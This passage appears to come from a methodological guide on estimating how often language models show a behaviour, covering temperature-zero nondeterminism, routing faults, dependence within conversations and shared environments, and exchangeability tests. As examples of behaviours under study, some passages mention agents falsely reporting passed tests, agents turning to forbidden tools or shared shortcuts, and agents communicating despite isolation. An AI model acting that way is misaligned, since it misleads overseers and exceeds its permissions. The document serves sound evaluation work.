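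Stored results can change the order of additions, as batch size does. Many servers store intermediate results for a prompt they have already processed so that they don't have to compute them again, though they still draw every reply afresh. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the software handles 128 positions in blocks of 32. If it processes them all together, it needs four blocks. If 80 of them are already stored and 48 are new, it needs three blocks for the stored part and two for the rest, which changes the sums. A second request with the same prompt may therefore involve different arithmetic from the first.

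The output of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components (the "experts"), can vary by more than rounding. Karvonen and colleagues point out that experts have limited capacity, so the other requests in the batch can affect which experts process a token. They also found that harmless differences between two types of GPU were large enough to make it hard to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

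### What varies at temperature zero

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The lab then switched to arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

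Nothing in the sampler was random, so the eight original replies that said "New York City" reflect how often the server's load changed the rounding in favour of that continuation, not a 0.8% propensity of the model to write it. Rounding can only reverse the order of two logits that are nearly equal, so at temperature 1 the model would choose the two continuations about equally often at that point. On another day, the split at temperature zero could be quite different. Neighbouring requests also tend to meet similar loads, so the replies are probably not exchangeable.

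At temperature 1 the same rounding errors matter much less, because they change each token's probability, and therefore the propensity, only slightly. At temperature zero the probability of a reply is either 0 or 1 for a given set of logits, and a tiny change in the logits can switch it. Someone who repeats a prompt at temperature zero to "average out the noise" is averaging over the provider's traffic. However, the differences between replies may not matter for the behaviour being measured. For example, Queens is in New York City, so a judge who checks whether the birthplace is correct would pass both versions.

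Removing the variation makes generation slower. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short replies with a smaller model in 26 seconds using the default routines and 42 seconds using an improved version of the fixed-order ones. This is probably why the fixed-order mode is off by default in vLLM, another popular serving program. vLLM's *Reproducibility* says that a live server needs this mode for reproducible results, and that even then they are reproducible only on the same hardware and software version. An evaluator who uses somebody else's API usually can't turn this mode on.

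### An audit of repeated requests

Zhu and Zhang set out to test whether a model could judge, from part of a worked solution, whether the final answer would be correct. They preregistered their design, fixing the procedure and the pass marks before collecting data. They began by checking whether the model's judgments were stable. The model failed this check, and the paper became an audit of the model as a judge.

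Zhu and Zhang sent the judge 100 requests, each asking it to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. When they sent the same requests again the next day, 78 of the rankings were identical, fewer than the 99 they had required. No requests failed, and neither the model name nor any other information that the provider returned had changed.

They first thought something changing overnight had caused this. To check, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days, with at least two hours between rounds, and compared every round with every other. The median agreement was 0.805 between rounds on the same day and 0.800 between rounds on different days, so the judge was not measurably more consistent within a day than across days.

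A repetition over five more days in August 2026 gave 0.815 and 0.810, but same-day agreement ranged from 0.78 on the least stable day to 0.825 on the most stable. Zhu and Zhang recorded nothing that would have identified the least stable day in advance. A model's consistency over one afternoon is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to its consistency later in the week.

Changing provider didn't produce full agreement either. In a further 4,000 requests, the median same-day agreement was 0.740 for a model from Mistral, 0.775 for Alibaba's Qwen, 0.850 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.879 for a model from DeepSeek. For all four, agreement between days was about the same as agreement within a day.

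Zhu and Zhang also tested an open-weights judge on their own server, with vLLM's fixed-order mode turned on. While the server was otherwise idle, 1.28% of the rankings disagreed between rounds. With eight other streams of requests running, 10.75% disagreed, an 8.4-fold rise. These figures leave out malformed rankings. The preregistered rule counted those as disagreements, which gave rates of 7.2% and 17.0%, a rise of only about 2.4-fold.

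The rankings varied even with the fixed-order mode on, which is surprising because Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies with its own routines. Zhu and Zhang don't identify the cause, and vLLM's *batch invariance* describes the feature as still under active development. Zhu and Zhang tested one model on one type of GPU at one level of load. Their results show that load can produce as much inconsistency as they saw on the commercial services, but don't establish that load caused the inconsistency on those services.

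These percentages are not propensities, and they would probably overstate the problem for someone estimating one, because a ranking of ten items contains 45 pairwise comparisons and a single swap makes the whole ranking count as different. In the original next-day test, only 78% of the rankings matched exactly, but the judge chose the same best solution in 95% of cases and put 98.6% of the pairs in the same order. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring items. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their own task gave the judge many near-ties to break.

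An earlier part of the project shows the amplification more directly. The judge gave a probability that each solution was correct, and these probabilities changed by a median of only 0.0067 when the judging was repeated. But the rankings they implied had a median correlation of 0.40 between repetitions, because the closest two solutions in a group typically had probabilities less than a billionth apart.

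A judge that decides whether a transcript shows a false report gives a yes-or-no verdict, so a small change in its probability matters only near the cut-off. An evaluator can measure how often verdicts change by sending the same transcripts to the judge twice. If they change too often, combining several verdicts helps. In a simulation based on their measurements, Zhu and Zhang found that merging nine rankings into one would raise exact agreement from about 0.80 to 0.999.

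### Changes behind a model name

Even a precise model name doesn't fix the whole configuration. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, in its Claude documentation, states that the weights behind a model ID never change. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under the same ID, sometimes with minor effects on behaviour. If an evaluator is measuring how often harmful replies occur, a stricter classifier that blocks more of them would lower the measured rate even though the model hasn't changed. For some older Claude models, the API also accepts an alias, a shorter name that refers to the latest dated version. An evaluator who uses an alias may therefore sample from two different sets of weights in the same batch if a new version is released partway through.

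Some APIs return a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the serving set-up. In the audit by Zhu and Zhang, it was a poor guide to whether replies would agree. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day's requests, and pairs of replies with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often (85.4%) than pairs with different ones (88.4%). DeepSeek returned one constant fingerprint, but its rankings still varied. Two other services returned none. The fingerprint is worth logging because it may help explain a later change, but a constant fingerprint does not show that the replies share a distribution.

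The same model can behave very differently when a different company serves it. Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weights model Kimi K2, compared other companies' versions of it with a reference version. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some reached only 61–72% similarity on coarse statistics of how the model called tools. A complete description of a configuration therefore includes the provider as well as the model's name.

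There is also some evidence that a model's performance varies with the hour and the day of the week. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports this pattern in a dated version of GPT-4o that received the same physics problem ten times at each time point, at temperature 1. If the pattern is real, samples from a Monday morning and a Saturday night don't have the same distribution. Single scores averaged 0.632 with a standard deviation of 0.260, so an average of ten would vary by about 0.08 from chance alone. The pattern therefore has to be judged over many weeks, not from any two time points.

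In *Agents of Discovery*, GPT-4.1 worked on one task over five days that included a weekend. Its average results were fairly stable, though replies came faster at the weekend, presumably because the servers were less busy. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, since the models and tasks differed and five days are too few to reveal a weekly cycle. The cause of a daily rhythm is unclear. Ordinary rounding errors should barely affect an average at temperature 1, so a large effect would need another cause that varies with load, such as requests going to servers with different settings.

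### When some requests reach the wrong servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that, from 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. These servers gave worse replies. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic among its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Over the whole period, about 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

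The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore kept getting bad results while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. The company's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

The error rate also depended on where an evaluator bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

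A second fault in the same period shows that batch size can sometimes affect more than rounding. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, a bug made this method return completely wrong results, and it could drop the most likely token. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Such a fault can change a propensity substantially even at temperature 1.

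Anthropic states that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or the time of day. The two faults were accidents, but deliberate changes would distort an evaluator's estimate in the same way.

To see how much routing can matter, suppose that the correct servers produce false reports at a rate of 2% and the wrong ones at a rate of 10%. (Both rates are invented.) Let 16% of the traffic go to the wrong servers, as in the worst hour. If the router chooses afresh for every request, the samples are i.i.d. at a rate of

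$$0.84 \times 0.02 + 0.16 \times 0.10 = 0.0328$$

and the usual formulas work.

Now suppose the router chooses once per session and keeps to its choice. Before the session starts, the chance of a false report on any request is still 3.28%, but all the samples in the session share a rate of either 2% or 10%. This is the hidden coin toss again, with unequal odds. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variance of single outcomes that comes from differences between sessions:

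$$\rho = \frac{0.84 \times 0.16 \times (0.10 - 0.02)^2}{0.0328 \times (1 - 0.0328)} \approx 0.027$$

This looks negligible, but its effect grows with the number of samples per session. For sessions of $m$ samples, the design effect, the factor by which the grouping multiplies the variance of the estimated rate, is

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

For 200 samples from one session, the variance of the estimated rate is about 6.4 times what it would be if the samples were independent, so they are worth only about $200/6.4 \approx 31$ independent samples. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points, while the formula for independent samples gives 1.3. A typical session will show either about four false reports in 200 or about 20, so the overall average of 6.6 is not typical of either kind of session.

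Collecting more samples from the same session hardly helps. However long the session lasts, its samples can never be worth more than $1/\rho$, or about 37, independent ones. Spreading the same 200 requests over more sessions works much better:

| Sessions | Samples in each | Equivalent number of independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 31 |
| 2 | 100 | 54 |
| 10 | 20 | 132 |
| 20 | 10 | 161 |
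| 200 | 1 | 200 |

An evaluator may not know what counts as a session. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use a new client for every request, which clears the context, but a router can still identify the account or the network address. It can also send prompts with the same opening to the same machine to reuse stored calculations, and repeated samples of one prompt all have the same opening. Anthropic doesn't say whether its router would have treated a fresh request from the same account as a follow-up. It is safer to spread the requests over several accounts and days, where the provider allows it, and to treat each combination of account and day as a group.

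Which rate to estimate also depends on what the evaluator is studying. If it is the model as its developers intended it to run, the rate is 2%, and the evaluator should discard samples from faulty servers if they can identify them. They should keep those samples if they are studying what users receive, for which the rate is 3.28%. That rate holds only while 16% of traffic is misrouted. When the share was 0.8%, the same invented rates would have given 2.06%, so 200 separate sessions within the worst hour would have given a good estimate for that hour but a poor one for the rest of August.

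## Samples that share a conversation or an environment

Misrouted requests can make samples dependent without the evaluator knowing. Evaluators can also create dependence by collecting many answers in one conversation or letting several agent runs use the same workspace.

At every turn of a conversation, the software sends the model the whole exchange so far, so the fiftieth answer has the previous 49 in its prompt. For a question $x$, the joint probability of $n$ answers is

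$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

With separate requests, every factor in the joint probability would be $P(y_i \mid x)$, so the order would not matter. In a conversation, swapping two answers changes the prompts for other answers. The product could still be the same for every order, but a language model's design does not guarantee this, so successive answers are generally not exchangeable.

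### Three ways to get 50 answers

An evaluator who wants 50 answers to one question could ask it in 50 separate conversations, ask it 50 times in one conversation, or send a single request for a list of 50 different answers. Each method produces 50 rows in a results file.

| Method | What each answer depends on | Expected dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 fresh requests | The question only | None, if the serving system behaves |
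| 50 turns of one conversation | The question and all earlier answers | Positive if the model repeats itself, negative if it varies its answers; it can change with the turn |
| One list of 50 different answers | The request and all earlier items | Negative, because each answer rules itself out for the rest of the list |

Banning repeats can distort the measured rate of a behavior. The coding agent in the two-token example has only four possible replies, and two of them are false reports. If someone asks for a list of four different replies and the model complies, 50% of the list will be false reports at either temperature, whereas the rate with fresh requests is 32% at temperature 1 and 15.7% at temperature 0.5. Real models have far more than four possible replies, so the distortion is less predictable. For example, if most false reports share one common wording, a list will contain that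 wording only once.

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question in 30 fresh requests and in 30 turns of one conversation. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 in about 70% of fresh requests. In a conversation, where it could see its earlier digits, it chose each digit about 10% of the time. On questions asking for a random choice, the average share of its favourite answer fell from 0.77 in fresh requests to 0.29 in conversations. The share fell less on hard factual questions (0.68 to 0.39) and matters of opinion (0.89 to 0.68), and hardly changed on easy questions. Because the effect varies so much by question type, no standard correction can convert a frequency from a conversation into a rate for fresh requests.

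Vo and colleagues conclude that single-turn tests may overestimate bias, since a model can correct itself once its earlier answers are in the context. But the single-turn and multi-turn frequencies describe different configurations, so neither corrects the other. Someone who opens a new chat and asks for a digit will get a 7 about 70% of the time, whatever the model would do on the thirtieth turn.

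In other tasks, an early answer makes similar later answers more likely. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models rely too heavily on their own earlier wrong attempts. The average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first attempted one in the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so some of this gap may have other causes. Still, an agent that claims once that its tests passed could easily repeat the claim for the rest of the conversation, and 50 turns would then provide little more information than one.

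Lists can show negative dependence even when repeats are allowed. *Failure to Mix* (2025) prompted models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. At a stated probability of 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of 100 separate calls. When one prompt asked for two or three answers, the later ones compensated for the earlier ones. In lists of ten answers, all five models tended to give exactly one "1". Independent draws can't do this reliably, because at any fixed rate the chance of exactly one "1" in ten is at most 39%. The totals therefore vary less than they would if the answers were independent, but this extra precision doesn't help an evaluator estimate the rate for separate requests.

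*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested how well models produce random numbers from specified distributions. When the models wrote all the numbers in one response, the best model passed a statistical check for 40% of the distributions, and the median model passed for 7%. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the eleven models passed for none. Samples listed in one response are therefore a poor guide to how the same models behave when asked for one sample at a time.

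An item's position in a list can also matter. *Low-Cost Generation and Evaluation of Dictionary Example Sentences* (2024) measured how often a model's sentences beat those from an existing dictionary. In lists of five, the win rate fell from 81.3% for the first sentence to 74.8% for the fourth and 75.6% for the fifth. The first sentence also won slightly less often than a sentence requested on its own (84.4%). No earlier items could have influenced it, so if that difference is real, it comes from the wording of the request. In that case, keeping only the first item of a list would not be equivalent to requesting a single item.

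Methods that show a model its earlier answers are still useful for finding out what it can produce. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared independent sampling with requesting several answers at once and with generating answers one at a time while showing the model the previous ones. Both alternatives gave more varied answers of comparable quality. An evaluator who needs one example of a behaviour might prefer them, but estimating how often the behaviour occurs requires a fresh request for each sample.

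### Exchangeability inside one context

Answers that depend on each other can still be exchangeable, as with the hidden coin toss. Suppose a model predicts coin flips and, after seeing $h$ heads in $t$ flips, gives the next head a probability of

$$\frac{1+h}{2+t}$$

If the model generates the flips itself, with its earlier output in context, the series heads-heads-tails has probability $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac14 = \frac1{12}$. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads each have probability $\frac12 \times \frac13 \times \frac24 = \frac1{12}$. Each flip changes the forecast for the next one, but only the number of heads affects the probability of the series. The model's forecasts are the Bayesian forecasts for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

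Researchers have asked whether language models make exchangeable predictions. Models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. One explanation is that they infer a hidden quantity from the examples, as a Bayesian would. If the examples are interchangeable, a Bayesian's predictions for them must be exchangeable.

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* gives a formal definition. Write $q(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$ for the probability a model gives to the next token after the tokens so far, and multiply these predictions along a series:

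$$Q(z_1, \dots, z_n) = q(z_1)\, q(z_2 \mid z_1) \cdots q(z_n \mid z_1, \dots, z_{n-1})$$

Doing this for every length defines a probability distribution over infinite sequences. The model is *in-context exchangeable* if that distribution is exchangeable. A model of ordinary prose does not meet this definition, so the definition matters mainly for contexts that list interchangeable observations. The paper's experiments use small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) trained on sequences of zeros and ones. According to the paper, real-world models fit the underlying theory loosely at best.

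A model could fail every test of in-context exchangeability and still give i.i.d. replies to fresh requests, because no reply appears in another's prompt. Even if the model passed them, a conversation would not be a good substitute for fresh requests. Under the coin-flip rule above, 50 fresh requests for a first flip have an 88% chance of giving between 20 and 30 heads. If the model generates 50 flips in one context, every total from 0 to 50 is equally likely, so the chance of 20 to 30 heads is only 22%. The intraclass correlation is $1/3$, so the design effect is $1 + 49/3 \approx 17$ and the 50 flips give about as much information as three independent samples.

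### Tests of in-context exchangeability

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which every exchangeable sequence must have:

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n}) \quad \text{for every } k \geq 1$$

Falck and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have results so far. A company has a language model generate the missing patients one by one, adding each to the prompt. The forecast for patient 100, averaged over many such runs, should equal the forecast for patient 51, because the model has received no new data. If the average moves, the model has changed its forecast by reading its own output, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination". The forecasts may still change within a single run. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language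 Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) makes this point about simulated survey respondents, where each one added to the context can legitimately alter the next.

Falck and colleagues gave six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, 50 outcomes of a biased coin and let them continue the sequence. They checked whether the drift stayed within the range expected from a Bayesian reference model. Most models passed for continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent at 100 flips. When the data came from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had failures in a version that described patients' symptoms in words.

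The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of going wrong at each step accumulates. If that chance is 1% per step, 22% of continuations of 25 flips will contain at least one deviation, as will 63% of continuations of 100 flips. A model whose single forecasts are nearly always right could therefore fail on long continuations. The models that Falck and colleagues tested are also several generations old.

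In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told the open-weights model Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, and read the probability of each option from its logits. The average distribution drifted over roughly the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then settled. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the later stability is necessary for the property but doesn't prove it.

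The answers also did not settle at the distribution that fresh requests give. On one set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when its answer was taken from the frequencies in a long sequence. Accuracy returned to 78% when the prompt already contained five answers from fresh requests. Kim and colleagues argue that these "seed" answers leave the long-run average unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with a jump of 28 points. Their argument seems to hold only if the seeds are drawn from the repeated-answer sequence itself, but they got their seeds by asking the question directly. A propensity estimated from one context can therefore be wrong for fresh requests, even if the frequency within that context is stable.

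Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples changes a model's predictions but argue that this worsens them only slightly. After 256 zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts were 0.020 bits per prediction worse than the ideal Bayesian ones. They trace the order effect to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents each token's position. Small transformers that they trained without it gave the same forecast for every order, up to rounding. Their measure suits people who care about average prediction quality, but it is less reassuring for someone estimating a rare behaviour, because the same forecasts differed from the Bayesian ones by about four percentage points, twice the size of a 2% propensity.

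Other studies of coin flips also find that models update their forecasts in the right direction. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes most of the error to poor starting assumptions and finds the updating consistent with Bayes' rule. *BayesBench* (2026), however, finds that over 100 flips, smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' forecasts often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. If a model overreacts like this to its own output, a few early answers could determine the rest of a conversation.

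Evaluators can avoid this debate by taking one answer from each context or, if they want to know how a model behaves over many turns, by counting each conversation as one sample. The same precaution applies to a judge, because its verdicts may become dependent if it grades many transcripts in one context.

### Agent runs that affect each other

An agent's run consists of many dependent steps, but this isn't a problem if the whole run counts as one sample. Separate runs can become dependent if one run changes something that is visible to another.

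| What runs may share | How one run can affect another | What to reset |
|---|---|---|
| Files, installed software, running processes | A run finds a script or test report that an earlier run left behind | Start each run from the same saved image of the machine |
| Memory | The agent reads notes it made in an earlier run | Give each run an empty memory and a fresh context |
| Accounts | An earlier run has spent the budget, sent an email or changed a password | Create a new account with the same starting state |
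| Rate limits | Parallel runs exhaust a common quota, and other runs' tools start to fail | Give each run its own quota |
| Live websites | One run edits a page or posts a comment that another run reads | Use a private copy of the site and restore it each time |

When runs exhaust a shared quota, tools can fail, and a failing tool can change the behaviour under study. PropensityBench deliberately makes the safe tool fail and measures whether agents turn to the forbidden one. If a shared quota causes such failures by accident, the measured rate will depend on how many runs the evaluator started at once. Live websites also change for reasons unrelated to the test, so Monday's runs and Friday's may have different rates even if no run affects another.

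Runs on separate machines can still be dependent if the agents communicate with each other. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported communication between agents that should have been isolated.

Interaction can shift the rate as well as the margin of error. Suppose an isolated agent has a 1% chance of discovering a forbidden shortcut, and always uses it if it does. Now let 100 agents share a message board, and suppose that one discovery is enough for all of them to use the shortcut. The chance that at least one agent finds it is

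$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

so the probability that any given run shows the behaviour rises from 1% to 63%. Within one group, the observed frequency will be either 0% or 100%. If the agents all start together and have equal access to the board, their results are even exchangeable, since swapping two agents changes nothing. The order of the results therefore gives no warning.

When a reset fails, the group of interacting runs becomes the unit of analysis. Two runs belong to the same group if any chain of files, accounts or messages connects them. The evaluator calculates one frequency for each group and estimates the standard error from the variation between groups. Suppose that, in ten separate groups of 100 agents, every agent uses the shortcut in six groups and none does in the other four. The estimate is 60%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Treating the 1,000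 agents as independent would wrongly give 1.5 points. If all 1,000 agents shared one board, they would form a single group, and the evaluator could not calculate a standard error from the data.

The 60% estimates how often an agent uses the shortcut when 100 agents can talk to each other, which may be worth knowing if people will deploy them that way. It does not estimate an isolated agent's propensity, and adjusting the margin of error cannot change that. If the agents ran one after another, the evaluator can still use the first run in each clean environment, because no earlier run could have affected it. Otherwise, they have to fix the reset and collect new samples.

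## Testing whether a set of samples is exchangeable

Drifting servers, sticky sessions and failed resets can create patterns in the order of an evaluator's results. If the samples are exchangeable, every ordering of the same outcomes was equally likely, so the order that occurred should look like a typical shuffle. An evaluator can check this without knowing the underlying rate.

### The permutation test

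Suppose an agent makes a false report in 8 of 200 runs, and 7 of the 8 come in the first 100 runs. To find out whether chance could easily have produced this, the evaluator can run a permutation test:

1. Choose a statistic that depends on the order, such as the number of false reports in the first half.
2. Calculate it for the recorded order.
3. Shuffle the 200 outcomes many times and calculate it for each shuffle.
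4. Find the share of shuffles that are at least as extreme as the recorded order. This share is the p-value.

There are about 55 trillion ways to place 8 false reports among 200 runs, so evaluators usually try a random selection of perhaps 10,000 shuffles. In this case a formula gives the exact answer. The chance of at least 7 in the first half is

$$\frac{\binom{100}{7}\binom{100}{1} + \binom{100}{8}}{\binom{200}{8}} \approx 0.032$$

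The one-sided figure of 3.2% is appropriate if the evaluator had predicted a fall in advance, for example because the provider had announced an update. If they would have found 7 false reports in the second half just as surprising, they need the two-sided figure, about 6.5%. So even a split of 7 to 1 is weak evidence of a change.

The test has little power when events are few. With 8 false reports, only a split of 8 to 0 gives a two-sided p-value below 5% (0.7%). If the true rate had fallen from 6% to 2% halfway through, a set of 200 runs with 8 false reports would have that split only about 10% of the time. With 5 or fewer events, no split gives a p-value below 5%. The test has much more power with more data. If 60 of 80 false reports came in the first half of 2,000 runs, the p-value would be below 0.01%.

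### Trends, clusters and bad days

Comparing two halves is a crude way to look for gradual drift, and it can miss other problems altogether. The same shuffling procedure works with any statistic, so the evaluator can choose one that suits the fault they suspect. For 8 events in 200 runs:

| Suspected fault | Statistic | Result under random shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | Average position of the events | 100.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 |
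| One run affects the next | Number of neighbouring pairs in which both runs show the behaviour | Two or more pairs in 2.7% of shuffles |
| One bad day out of ten, with 20 runs on each | Largest number of events on any day | Four or more in 4.0% of shuffles |

Suppose the false reports came in runs 6, 15, 22, 41, 58, 73, 90 and 150. Their average position is 57, about 2.2 standard deviations below the expected value, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 3%. Comparing halves gave 6.5% for the same results. An evaluator who tries both statistics and reports the smaller p-value will raise false alarms too often. The evaluator should choose one statistic in advance or, to use both, calculate both p-values for every shuffle and count how often the smaller one is at least as low as the smaller one from the actual results.

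A similar problem arises with days and servers. The chance of four or more events on Wednesday is 0.4%, which is the right figure if the evaluator suspected Wednesday before looking. If they noticed Wednesday because it was the worst of ten days, the right figure is the chance of four or more events on at least one of the ten days, which is 4.0%.

The evaluator also has to decide which outcomes to shuffle. With several prompts, they should shuffle only within each prompt, because exchangeability across prompts is not plausible. If they know that runs in the same session share a rate and want to test for a trend across sessions, they should keep each session together and shuffle the order of the sessions. Otherwise the test may reject because of the shared rate within sessions, even if there is no trend.

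### Run labels in a coding benchmark

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, studied 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. Their analysis assumes that the five attempts at a problem are independent given its success rate. To test this assumption, they applied checks like these to the 14 models whose settings had stayed consistent.

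They first asked whether the pass rate depended on the run's number, from 1 to 5. If $G_j$ is the number of problems a model passed in run $j$ and $L_i$ is the number of runs in which it passed problem $i$, Cochran's Q for $c$ runs is

$$Q = \frac{(c-1)\left[c\sum_j G_j^2 - \left(\sum_j G_j\right)^2\right]}{c\sum_i L_i - \sum_i L_i^2}$$

The numerator grows when some runs do better than others, and the denominator scales it by the variation expected from shuffling results within each problem. If the run number makes no difference, Q averages about $c - 1$, which is 4 here, so the total over the 14 models should be about 56. The totals were 42.7 for one prompt and 53.8 for the other, with p-values of 0.90 and 0.56. The largest gap in pass rate between any two runs was 1.4 percentage points.

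The second check tested whether runs with neighbouring numbers agreed more often than other pairs. It used only problems with mixed results, since pairs always agree on the rest. Neighbouring runs agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%, with a p-value of 0.09. A shared server or session would normally make neighbouring runs agree more often than other pairs.

Neither check found a problem, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes little. They submitted all the requests for a model and prompt as one batch job, and the provider could process them in any order. The run numbers therefore don't record the order in which replies were generated, so the checks could not detect drift over the hours a job takes. They also could not detect a fault that affects all five runs of a problem equally, such as a stored reply returned every time. Both checks drew information from only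 the 537 of 2,772 combinations of model, prompt and problem that had mixed results.

### Comparing two endpoints

An evaluator can also compare one set of samples with another, rather than look for patterns within a single set. The second set might come from the same service a month earlier, or from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for whether two endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) have the same distribution of replies to a set of prompts.

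Replies of any length almost never match exactly, so counting identical ones is no use with small samples. Gao and colleagues use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two replies are. Their kernel $k$ counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the reference and $z$ and $z'$ are replies from the service, the distance between the two distributions, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

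$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y, y')] + E[k(z, z')] - 2\,E[k(y, z)]$$

The distance is large if replies resemble others from the same source more than they resemble replies from the other source. For the coding agent with two-token replies, two replies at temperature 1 share 1.14 tokens on average, two at temperature 0.5 share 1.47, and a pair with one from each shares 1.26, so the distance is about 0.1. The evaluator can get a p-value from another permutation test, by pooling the replies and shuffling the labels "reference" and "service".

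In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies per prompt from each source. The altered versions included models with weights stored at lower precision and models that produced text with a hidden statistical watermark. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power was 77.4%, so it would typically miss about a quarter of such changes. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, but it detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

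They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine providers, that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven of the 31 failed, and one provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test. These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same providers today.

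A failed test doesn't mean that the rate of the behaviour being estimated is different. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance and the difference in accuracy on coding problems. Passing is not conclusive either, because their kernel compares tokens position by position. For example, if one endpoint answers "Tests passed" or "All skipped" with equal probability, and another answers "Tests skipped" or "All passed" with equal probability, each token is equally common at each position in both. The distance is then zero, although the two endpoints never give the same reply. If only one behaviour matters, comparing its rate at the two endpoints is better, though this needs many samples if the behaviour is rare.

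Tests with more access need much smaller samples. Karvonen and colleagues replay a provider's tokens using the provider's seed, and could detect 4-bit weights almost without error from 300 tokens. The simulations by Gao and colleagues used 250 replies, which contained up to 12,500 tokens in total.

### Checking results as they arrive

A permutation test with a 5% threshold has a 5% false-alarm rate if the evaluator runs it once, but the rate can be far higher if they repeat the test after every new sample and stop at the first significant result. An evaluator who monitors a service for months therefore needs a test that controls the false-alarm rate across repeated checks.

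*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Nobody outside the providers knew when real changes had occurred, so the threshold for a "suspected change" was partly a matter of judgement. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduces the cost of monitoring by using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model can switch which token is more likely, so these prompts are good for detecting changes in the model but poor evidence of whether a propensity has changed.

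An evaluator can control the false-alarm rate by treating the test as a series of bets. Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and sees the outcomes two at a time. If exactly one run in a pair shows the behaviour, the gambler bets on whether it was the first or the second, using any pattern in the earlier outcomes. Otherwise there is no bet. Under exchangeability the two orders are equally likely, so no strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every pair and reject exchangeability when the wealth reaches 20 dollars, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

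Suppose the outcomes strictly alternate, and the gambler assigns probability 3/4 to the order seen in earlier pairs. Each correct bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by $2 \times 3/4 = 1.5$, so eight correct bets in a row bring it above 20 dollars.

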